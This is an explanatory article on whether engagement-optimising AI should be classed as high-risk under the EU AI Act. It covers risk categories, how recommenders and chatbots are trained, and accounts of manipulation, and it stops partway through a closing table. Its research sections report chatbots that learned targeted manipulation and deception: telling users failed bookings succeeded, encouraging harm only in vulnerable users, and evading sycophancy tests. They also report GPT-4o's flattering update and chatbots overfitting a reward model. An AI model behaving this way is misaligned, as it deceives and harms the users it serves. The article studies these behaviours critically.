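# Should AI that maximises engagement be classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act and laws like it?

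## The AI Act's risk categories and the systems in dispute

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few practices. Systems for a longer list of uses, which the Act labels high-risk, may go on the market only under strict rules. Most other AI faces few new rules or none.

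Engagement-optimising AI mostly falls into that last group. The term covers systems whose developers choose or train the outputs to increase how long people spend on a service, how often they return, how much they interact with it or how much they pay. One example is a model that picks the next clip in a video app. The Act's high-risk list has no entry for maximising engagement, and people disagree about whether it should. Supporters of an entry argue that products built to hold attention can damage health and self-control, especially in children, and that a high-risk label would make companies look for this damage before release. Opponents argue that the Act's bans and other EU laws already cover the worst conduct, and that a label broad enough to cover a harmful feed would also cover a harmless puzzle game. Legislatures elsewhere that sort AI by risk face the same choice.

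### The four categories

The European Commission's web guide *AI Act* divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The law bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk, places strict duties on high-risk systems and transparency duties on limited-risk ones, and imposes almost no duties on systems with minimal or no risk.

Article 5 of the Act now prohibits nine practices, including social scoring and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. Two others, harmful manipulation or deception and harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, are relevant to AI that maximises engagement. Nobody may sell, put into service or use an AI system for a prohibited practice in the EU, however well documented or supervised the system is.

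A high-risk system stays legal, but its provider must meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight before putting it on the market. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that classifying systems as high-risk "does not mean that their use is prohibited". The Commission, the EU's executive, published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026. It is the most detailed official reading of the high-risk rules so far, but even a final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give authoritative interpretations of the Act.

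There are two routes into the high-risk category. One runs through product safety law: the AI is a safety component of a regulated product, or is such a product itself, and the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Software in a surgical robot is the standard illustration. The other route is Annex III, a list covering eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
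- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Each area covers only the few uses listed under it, so a system can work in one of these areas without being high-risk. The list includes software that marks exams counting towards a final grade, for example, but not a tutoring program that adjusts its exercises to the pupil. The Commission can add uses by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, if the conditions in Article 7 are met.

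The third category carries duties of disclosure. The main example, according to the Belgian telecoms regulator BIPT, is that a company must tell people that they are interacting with an AI. Nearly everything else falls into the fourth category. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, places spam filters, personalised product suggestions and computer games that use AI there. The last two closely resemble the systems in dispute.

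The categories overlap more than the usual pyramid diagram suggests. A high-risk chatbot can also be subject to disclosure rules. The manipulation bans apply to all AI systems, so even a video feed in the lowest category is illegal if it meets the test in Article 5.

### Providers, deployers and intended purpose

The Act divides responsibility between two main roles. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own professional activity, which excludes someone scrolling at home. A company that builds and runs its own video feed is both provider and deployer. If a game studio rents a personalisation engine from a software vendor, the studio is the deployer and the vendor is the provider.

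Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, but a deployer takes them on if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

Under Annex III, a system's category depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use for which the provider intends the system. The evidence for that purpose is the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The European Commission's draft calls a match between that purpose and a listed use the "only relevant determinant". Whether the system uses a neural network or a simpler method does not affect its category.

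Two examples in the draft show that a system's classification can depend on what it is used to detect. In both, an AI system uses much the same sensors to track a person's posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gaze. A games company's system that measures players' excitement and frustration is high-risk, because recognising emotions from biometric data is a listed use. That entry does not cover a carmaker's system that detects when a driver is falling asleep, because drowsiness is a physical state and not an emotion.

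Because the rule depends on what providers write about their own products, they can try to avoid it through careful wording. The European Commission anticipates this. Terms of service that rule out high-risk uses do not help a provider whose marketing or product positioning promotes them. If a provider presents a system as good for everything, without consistent limits, the system's purpose may include the high-risk uses too.

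Engagement raises a harder problem because a system's objective differs from its purpose. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat the objective as the internal goal the system works towards, such as minimising a cost function or maximising a cumulative reward. The purpose is external and covers what the product is for and where people use it. In the Commission's example, a corporate assistant has the objective of answering questions accurately and the purpose of helping a department do its work.

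Maximising engagement is usually an objective in this sense. A language app may train its reminders to maximise the number of days on which people open it, and its provider can truthfully say that the app is for learning Spanish. The Act classifies the app by that purpose, so an engagement target does not by itself make a system high-risk today. Providers would give the same answer to an entry for "AI intended to maximise engagement". Technical documentation might settle the argument, since an engineer's note that the model should lengthen sessions is evidence of what the provider intends. But the Act requires this documentation only for systems that are already high-risk.

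### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Act's rules take effect in stages. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved several of the dates. It delayed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

| Date | What applies |
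|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's definitions and the first eight bans, including those on manipulation and exploitation of vulnerabilities |
| 2 August 2025 | The chapter on penalties, apart from fines on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
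| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products regulated under Annex I |

Enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026. The bans had therefore been binding for eighteen months before enforcement began. The law firm COBALT points out that the Omnibus did not change the August 2026 start date for the transparency duties.

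Late technical standards caused the delay. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching duty. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Many national authorities were late as well.

Under the new dates, engagement systems would face no high-risk duties before December 2027, even if they were listed tomorrow. Older products might be exempt for longer, because under Article 111 as amended, the duties apply to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Companies retrain ranking models constantly, so whether the duties reach older products would depend largely on which changes authorities count as significant.

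The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, a body inside the Commission, sole power to supervise providers whose AI forms part of a very large online platform. A platform is very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission has designated it under the Digital Services Act. With some exceptions, the AI Office also has sole power over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both. National authorities supervise most of the rest.

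### Four example systems

Four composite products, not real brands, serve as test cases from here on. Each has a single target, whereas real companies usually balance several.

**The short-video feed.** To maximise watch time and return visits, a model picks each clip from a large pool by predicting how long the user will watch it and whether they will open the app again that day. The feed is a recommender system, meaning that it selects and ranks what a user sees. No use in Annex III covers choosing entertainment, so the feed falls in the minimal category. If the platform is very large, the AI Office supervises it, though the Office currently has little to enforce against it beyond the bans.

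**The language-learning app.** The app counts the consecutive days on which a learner finishes a lesson, shows the count as a streak, and sends reminders when the streak is about to break. A model chooses the timing and wording of each reminder to maximise the number of days on which people open the app. This too is minimal risk. The European Commission's draft lists language-learning software that is used voluntarily and leads to no recognised credential as an example outside the high-risk education uses. The reasoning is based on whether the software evaluates learners in a way that affects their education or career, not on streaks or reminders. If the app began issuing a certificate that public authorities recognise, the part that tests the learner could become high-risk, but the reminders would remain minimal risk unless they formed part of the same system.

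**The mobile game.** To maximise retention and spending, a model predicts which reward, discount or level of difficulty will keep a given player playing or lead them to buy something. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, lists video games as "not regulated" in its summary of the Act, and this game is in the minimal category. Using a camera to read players' emotions could make it high-risk, as the draft's example of the games company shows. It is a little odd that a studio runs a high-risk system if it reads frustration from players' faces to improve the game, but not if it infers frustration from a string of lost levels and uses the moment to offer a paid power-up.

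An **AI companion** is a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. Its developers train its replies partly to maximise conversation length and next-day return visits. It belongs in the transparency category, so since August 2026 the provider has had to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. The European Commission concludes that language-based companions are "not specifically classified as high-risk". A companion that infers feelings from a user's voice or face on a call may be high-risk under the entry for emotion recognition. That entry does not cover inferring feelings from typed words, because the text of a message is not biometric data.

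Parts of all four products may not legally be AI. Under Article 3(1), an AI system has to infer from its input how to generate outputs, and the European Commission excludes software that runs only on rules people have written. This excludes autoplay and the streak counter, which adds one after a day with a lesson and returns to zero after a day without one. It also excludes a treasure chest in the game that holds a rare item one time in fifty, if a designer fixed the odds, even though unpredictable rewards are among the best-known ways to keep people playing.

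The boundary is less clear for reminders. A reminder sent at seven every evening is plainly outside the Act. One sent at the average time the learner opened the app last month is probably outside it too, because the National Law Review's summary of the Commission's position puts predictors based on simple averages below the threshold for AI. A model that learns from millions of responses which message works on which learner does count as AI.

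This limits what a high-risk label could do. The European Commission's draft would stop a provider from splitting one high-risk system into several AI modules that each look harmless, because authorities would assess the modules together. It has no similar rule against replacing a learned component with a fixed one. A game studio that replaced its reward model with a lottery at set odds would take that feature outside the Act's scope, and players might not notice a difference.

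## How AI systems maximise engagement through rewards, timing and feedback

Most engagement-optimising AI runs in a loop. The service logs what people do, and a model uses the logs to predict how each person will respond to each possible output. The service picks the output with the best predicted response, then logs the person's actual response for the next round of training. Feeds, reminders and chatbots differ mainly in what they choose between and how far ahead they predict.

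### Ranking a feed

In the published code for its "For You" feed, X (2026), the social network formerly called Twitter, documents each step. When someone opens the feed, the system fetches their recent likes, replies, shares and other actions. It collects candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from the rest of the network, and filters out duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A neural network then estimates the probability that this person will take each of fifteen actions on each post. The actions include liking, replying, watching a video, lingering and pressing "not interested". A weighted sum turns the estimates into one score:

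score(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x)

Here x is a post, pᵢ(x) is the predicted probability that the user takes action i on it, wᵢ is the weight of that action, and n is the number of actions. After some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, the feed shows the highest-scoring posts.

The network learns the probabilities from data, but the company controls the weights and builds its goals into the system through them. X released its weights in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread by the commentator Peter Mick, lists the weight of a like as 0.708 and that of "not interested" as −55.72. With those weights, a one-in-ten chance of a like adds about 0.071 to a post's score, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of "not interested" subtracts about 0.056. So the ranking favours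 posts likely to prompt activity, but it also penalises posts likely to annoy the user.

Weights change often. By Mick's count, the weight for "not interested" was −43.2 in August and had changed four times by December. When Twitter first published ranking code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that a published table of weights is useful only if the company keeps it current. An inspector would also need updated weights each time they changed.

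A temporary change to a platform can have lasting effects because users' responses become training data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a content moderation campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, and the recommender learned from the new behaviour. As an unintended result, the platform became more engaging, even after the campaign had ended.

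### Choosing a reminder

Duolingo, which makes the best-known language app, uses a bandit algorithm to find out which of its pre-written reminders work. A bandit algorithm is a program that chooses repeatedly from the same options and gradually favours those that have worked. Here, a reminder works if the learner completes a lesson. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, and Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* compares the algorithm to a gambler who tries many slot machines and then plays the ones that pay out more.

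In 2020, Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles published a method that learns which wording to send in a reminder, in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*. The same approach could learn when to send a reminder if the options were times of day. Duolingo's engineers started with the results of about 200 million reminders sent over roughly five weeks. Duolingo's public version of the data shows which template each learner received and whether they responded within two hours.

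The algorithm compares each template only with others sent to the same type of learner, because raw success rates would be misleading. For example, a template that mentions a long streak goes only to people with long streaks, many of whom would do a lesson whatever the app sent. "Sleeping" in the paper's title refers to templates that are unavailable for some learners or on some days.

"Recovering" refers to novelty. A reminder loses force when a learner has just seen it and regains it after a rest, so the algorithm applies a penalty that fades. In simplified notation:

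s(a) = m(a) − c × 2^(−d/h)

The score s(a) of template a starts from m(a), its measured advantage over the alternatives. The number of days since this learner last saw the template is d, the penalty immediately after use is c, and h is the number of days in which the penalty halves. A template that the learner has never seen carries no penalty. The app then draws a template at random, with better odds for higher scores:

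P(a) = exp(s(a)/τ) ÷ Σ exp(s(b)/τ)

P(a) is the probability of sending template a, and the sum runs over every template b available to that learner that day. The temperature τ controls how much the app experiments. When τ is near zero, the app almost always sends the highest-scoring template, while a high value makes the choice almost random. Some randomness is useful because the app gets no data on reminders it never sends.

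Duolingo reported that within weeks more learners were completing lessons more often, and that the algorithm helped tens of thousands of new learners return. The best wording varied by course. "Time for [language]" worked very well for people learning Chinese but was usually not the best choice for those learning English. A completed lesson is a fairly benign reward for the algorithm to maximise, since it is what learners signed up for, but the algorithm would work just as well if the reward were minutes of use or purchases.

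### Timing and long-run engagement

Other companies have automated the timing. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022) describes how LinkedIn, the professional network, spreads notices that are not urgent, such as a colleague's work anniversary, over days or weeks. A second LinkedIn paper, *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022), gives a simple rule for when to send one:

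ΔF > κ

ΔF is the predicted gain in visits over a set period if the notification goes out now, and κ is a threshold. The gain is smaller soon after the last notification, so the rule spaces notifications out. A variant divides ΔF by the probability that the user would visit anyway, which favours people who are unlikely to visit unprompted. In an invented example, a gain of two percentage points counts as 0.04 for someone with a 50% chance of visiting unprompted and 0.4 for someone with a 5% chance.

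A notification that wins a visit today may also lead the user to switch notifications off next week. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that greedy choices of this kind can harm long-term engagement. Reinforcement learning addresses the problem by training a system on the rewards that follow a whole series of decisions. At Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, set out the ideal objective for one user, which in simplified notation is:

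J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ Rₜ ], summed from t = 0 to T

- θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the recommender, and J(θ) is the quantity that training should make as large as possible.
- t numbers the moments at which the system recommends something, up to the last one considered, T.
- Rₜ is the reward: 1 if the user returns or stays active within a set time after moment t, and 0 otherwise.
- γ is the discount factor, a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a return ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 of an immediate one.
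- E is the average over all the ways the interaction might go, given the recommender's choices and the user's reactions.

If Rₜ were minutes watched or money spent, the same formula would describe a video feed or a mobile game.

This objective is hard to optimise because return visits are sparse, come late and are difficult to credit to any one recommendation. Pinterest therefore looks for behaviour within a session that predicts later return, and adds predictions of that behaviour to the weighted sum. To find it, Wang and colleagues studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% then became active on at least three days a week for the next two weeks. Saving images and following chains of related ones were good predictors of this change. People who skimmed many topics were less likely to make it, once the researchers allowed for how much each person had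 seen.

The gains from any one change are small. Rewarding deeper sessions raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and total time in the app by 0.10%. Similar rewards in notifications raised weekly active users by about 0.11%. But companies run many such experiments and keep the changes that work.

One of Pinterest's experiments shows how a short test can mislead. The team penalised images that people opened and abandoned within a second. The home feed's overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed that retention was worsening among less active users. A second version, with a half-second limit for those users, raised total time by 0.35% while fewer people hid or reported content, so longer use coincided with better recommendations. *Is now a good time?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a live experiment at Twitter in which using reinforcement learning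 to time notifications improved retention.

### A reminder that users regret

A person can return to an app and regret it. In an invented example, a language app can send a user one reminder, either at noon or at 23:30.

| | Noon | 23:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the user opens it | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Minutes spent if opened | 5 | 20 |
| Value the user later puts on the session | +2 | −1 |
| Expected minutes | 0.5 | 6 |
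| Expected value to the user | +0.2 | −0.3 |

Each expected figure is the probability of opening multiplied by the amount. A system that maximises engagement would choose 23:30 because it brings twelve times as many expected minutes as noon, although noon would be better for the user. With different numbers, maximising engagement and maximising the user's benefit might lead to the same choice. For example, both objectives might favour 23:30 for a night owl who enjoys late lessons.

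The app logs openings and minutes but not the user's later opinion, so collecting more of the same data would not correct the choice. Asking users for that opinion would help only if the app gave their answers enough weight. Suppose the app maximises minutes plus value to the user, with each point of value counted as a number of minutes set by the company. The app would choose noon only if that number were above 11.

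Optimising for long-run engagement would discourage sessions that users regret only if the regret led them to mute or delete the app. A user who regrets the session but still comes back every night is recorded as a success.

### Variable rewards, streaks and near-misses

Some of the strongest techniques for holding attention need no AI. One is the variable reward, which comes unpredictably, like a rare item that has a one-in-fifty chance of appearing in each treasure chest. Players need fifty chests on average to get it, but about 36% of them still won't have it after fifty. Their chance is the same with every chest, so the odds are never a reason to stop at one point rather than another. Psychologists call this a variable-ratio schedule, and B. F. Skinner's animal experiments in the mid-twentieth century showed that it produces fast and persistent responses. A video feed has a similar pattern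 even if nobody sets the odds, because users cannot tell before swiping whether they will enjoy the next clip.

A near-miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two matching symbols out of three or a puzzle lost with one move to go. It can be a sign of progress in a puzzle, but it may also encourage a lottery player to try again, even though it doesn't help predict the next draw.

Streaks rely on the fear of loss. A learner who breaks a 36-day streak needs another 36 days to rebuild it, so the longer the streak, the more a learner loses by skipping a lesson. Deconstructor of Fun, a games-industry analysis site, reproduces a Duolingo reminder that appeals directly to this fear: "It would be a bummer to lose that 36 day streak."

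Personalisation lets a company use these techniques differently on each person. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of a game's players return with probability 0.4 after a discount and 0.1 after a free chest, and that the other half respond the opposite way. Giving everyone the same offer brings back 25% of players, while using a model to give each player the right offer brings back 40%. A game can also adjust its difficulty so that a player narrowly loses, then offer to sell them an extra move. The same model could make a level easier for someone about to give up in frustration, so personalisation alone does not determine whether a design is manipulative.

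### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot writes its replies instead of choosing them from a list, so the engagement target has to enter through training. In a common method, people compare two replies to the same message, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score replies the way those people would. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce replies with higher scores. A standard formula for training the reward model is:

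loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the conversation so far, y₁ is the reply the person preferred, y₂ is the other one, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Training minimises the loss, which is small when the preferred reply scores much higher. The chatbot therefore learns to sound accurate or to be charming, depending on which quality people reward.

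*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was "improving user engagement breadth and depth". Breadth is how regularly users engage, and depth is how much they engage, counting only users who engage at all. Meta's annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. After the public launch in July 2024, the team compared each of eight new versions with its predecessor in a seven-day test on randomly assigned users. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

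Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would send another message within ten minutes. Because data on user behaviour was noisy, the team used these predictions only to help select training examples, and annotators' preferences remained the main reward. The chatbots could also generate pictures without being asked, a feature Meta designed to make conversations more engaging.

Engagement depth fell by 2.9% with the twelfth version of the chatbot, even though the reward model scored its replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users. Training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model overrated. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

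*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations went on more than twice as long on average. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also predicted longer conversations. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed may be the ones who invite such messages. But a model trained to predict whether users will continue can learn the pattern whatever its cause. A developer who used that model to select training examples would risk favouring flirtation, unless other filters removed it.

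### Manipulation of simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a chatbot is trained directly on users' approval. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on conversations rated thumbs up or thumbs down by other language models playing the users. The 28 scenarios, with 128,000 different opening prompts, covered therapy-style chats, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions.

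Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy chats, the model encouraged drug use or violence when users wanted support for it. It learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users could not see the errors and disliked hearing about them. It also agreed with extreme political views.

In the first experiments, every user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic. The team therefore reran the therapy scenario with only 2% of users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them, responding properly to everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

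Adding safety examples did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began steering people away from making them. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same kind of training.

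The experiment involved no real people, and its conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over longer conversations was unstable and did not make the behaviour much worse. The results show that training a model to win approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial chatbots behave this way.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal,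 which had limited flattery.

Before release, automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April. On 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

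In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs up measures approval, not time spent, so this was not a case of maximising usage time. But it shows that users of a real product can reward behaviour the developer considers bad for them, and that a test based on what users like can miss the problem.

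### Ranking by stated preferences

Recommenders do not have to use engagement as their main signal. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues of 715 randomly selected X users. The users completed a survey on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and the researchers scored the posts in each user's feeds against that person's answers. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the user's values than posts that matched them. Its ranking formula gives angry and friendly replies the same points. The researchers' explanation for the result is that people engage more with content they disagree with, and the system counts their anger as interest.

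The team built a browser extension that re-ranks a user's feed by the values they state. In mathematical terms, such a system could keep the weighted sum and add a term:

score(x) = w₁p₁(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x) + λv(x)

Here v(x) estimates how well post x fits the user's stated preferences, and λ again sets how much that counts. Setting every w to zero would remove engagement from the ranking. Epstein warns that ranking by values could simply echo people's existing tastes. The researchers also suggest promoting posts that appeal to values shared across political divides.

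Companies can also keep optimising for engagement but stop counting some kinds of it. Mick reports that X now labels posts that push people to reply and, according to X, ignores predicted replies when ranking those posts. He could not confirm from the public code that the change was fully active.

Stated preferences are harder to collect than clicks, because users have to stop and answer a question. They can also be manipulated. A thumbs up is a stated preference, and in both the simulated bookings and the GPT-4o update it rewarded the wrong behaviour. Asking later would help in some cases. The user in the reminder example could report the next morning that the late session was a mistake, but a traveller will rate a chatbot that lied about a booking highly until they discover they have no ticket.

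## Persuasion, manipulation, dark patterns and addictive design

A system trained to keep people using a service can come to rely on good content, tricks or habit, and its usage logs may look much the same in each case. Critics call such systems manipulative, deceptive or addictive, often in the same sentence, but these words have different meanings, and what a law covers depends on which of them legislators choose.

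### What separates manipulation from persuasion

Persuasion means influencing people through reasons or open incentives that they can weigh and reject, such as a message that the next lesson takes five minutes or a discount with clear terms. Coercion leaves someone only one acceptable option. A person who hands over a wallet at gunpoint understands the situation and makes a sensible choice. Manipulation instead bypasses or impairs a person's ability to decide.

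Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that true statements can also be manipulative. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell them about real recent crashes.

Many forms of influence are neither rational argument nor manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the examples of dressing up for an interview and showing smokers graphic warnings, which may tell them nothing new. So an emotional appeal does not by itself make a notification manipulative.

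A feed has to rank clips somehow, but that does not justify every ranking. A company might argue that influence is unavoidable because some clip has to come first. Defenders of nudges, which steer people by changing how options appear without removing any, similarly argue that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. In response, the encyclopedia gives the example of a packed underground train, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another. That does not excuse a passenger who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

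### Manipulation as hidden influence

In an especially influential account, the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. It works by targeting weaknesses in how people make decisions, such as a tendency to overvalue what they are about to lose. For example, a mobile game might offer a player an extra move after a third defeat because a model predicts that the player is likely to pay then. The player sees the offer but not the reason for its timing. A player who knew the reason could allow for it, and perhaps close the game.

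The main objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that people ordinarily call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide the intention either. Carroll and colleagues instead class influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and as coercion if not. This definition of coercion is too broad, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip usually had another acceptable option. Neither reply answers the objection, which matters here because many engagement techniques, including streaks, are fully visible.

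It is also unclear what has to be hidden from users for a system to count as manipulative. Users of a video app may not know that a model picks the clips, how it picks them or what its developers trained it to maximise. If ignorance of any of these is enough, almost every recommender system manipulates almost all its users. If only ignorance of the model's existence counts, a one-line notice would end the manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how to define the Act's terms, accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that alerts chatbot users to manipulation, still defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

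Two other accounts of manipulation cover more of the cases where the influence is visible. On the trickery account, a manipulator induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, excessive guilt or attention fixed on something trivial. On the pressure account, a manipulator makes refusing unpleasant, for example by sulking, without going as far as coercion. The trickery account can miss nagging, which need not involve a trick, and the pressure account misses misdirection, which involves no pressure.

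In 2025, Robert Noggle tried to unite the two by describing both as ways of causing a mistake. He argues that people under manipulative pressure act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. This fits the case of a user who believes nothing false about a video feed but may still watch another clip after deciding to sleep. Whether all manipulative pressure works this way is still disputed.

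### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They developed this account for AI systems that may manipulate people without anyone planning it.

A system has an incentive to change a person when doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. The incentive exists if a path runs from the system's output, through the user's mood or habits, to the reward.

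In an invented example, a feed can open a user's first session with a documentary or a cliffhanger. With the documentary, each of the user's ten sessions lasts 5 minutes. With the cliffhanger, the first session lasts only 4 minutes, but the user forms a habit and the other nine last 8 minutes each. A system trained to maximise the length of the current session would choose the documentary (5 minutes against 4). One trained to maximise the total across all ten would choose the cliffhanger (76 minutes against 50), even if nothing in the model represented a habit. Platforms moved towards long-term objectives partly to reduce clickbait, as Carroll and colleagues note, but the change makes slow manipulation possible, and slow manipulation is harder to detect.

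A system can have an incentive to change people without manipulating them. For example, a program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless without one.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if its behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. This definition does not require the system to have a mind. It separates a systematic pattern from an accident, such as when a notification system might try a guilt-inducing message once, at random, and then drop it.

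Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Harm is harder to define. Under one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. An investigator applying this to a feed has to choose an alternative to compare it with, such as a feed in date order, a random feed, a competitor's feed or no app at all, and each comparison may give a different answer.

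The account does not settle cases, because nobody has fixed how much covertness or harm is enough to count as manipulation. Two inspectors could agree on every fact about a feed and still disagree about whether it is manipulative. Intent is also hard to measure, since proposed tests often require knowing how a model works internally. Carroll and colleagues accept that there is no agreed definition of manipulation and no reliable way to measure it.

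The part about incentives is still useful to a regulator without a verdict, because a developer can inspect and change a training objective before release, when there are no victims to study. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that an approximate definition of manipulation is enough for the law, provided it identifies the forms that governments should regulate.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

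An algorithm might try out many notifications and layouts and keep those that raise engagement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as plausible that such an algorithm would keep some that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. The algorithm, however, has no intentions of the ordinary kind.

One view is that manipulation never requires intent. Another is that it always does, so an algorithm, which has no intent, does not manipulate anyone. The second view would give companies an easy defence, because they could have a model do what they would not let a copywriter do. Some philosophers take a middle position and say that such technology manipulates only in a looser sense.

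Carroll and colleagues discuss a more exact test of intent by Henry Ashton, one of their co-authors. In its most basic version, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A reminder system like Duolingo's plausibly meets all four conditions for getting the learner to complete a lesson. Under this test, it does not intend the guilt that may have led the learner to do so, because its data records lessons, not feelings. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues comes closer to intending manipulation, because it learned to single out the simulated users who would reward harmful advice.

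Michael Klenk avoids the puzzle by defining manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals good reasons to act. Marcia Baron similarly argues that manipulation requires only the aim of getting someone to do something and recklessness about the means. Both views shift attention from the model to its developer. A company that keeps a reminder because it raises the response rate, and never checks why it does, is careless in this way, whatever happens inside the model.

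This answer is the most workable for regulators, because a company's tests and decisions leave records. But it could class any company that tests button colours without asking why one works better as manipulative. It would also clear a careful developer who missed something, even though the effect on users would be the same. A law can reduce the second problem by looking at effects as well as aims, and Article 5 of the AI Act refers to both.

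### How the legal notions differ

Manipulation, dark patterns and addictive design call for different evidence.

| | Dark pattern | Addictive design | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at issue | A choice on an interface | Use over weeks or months | The way an influence affects a decision |
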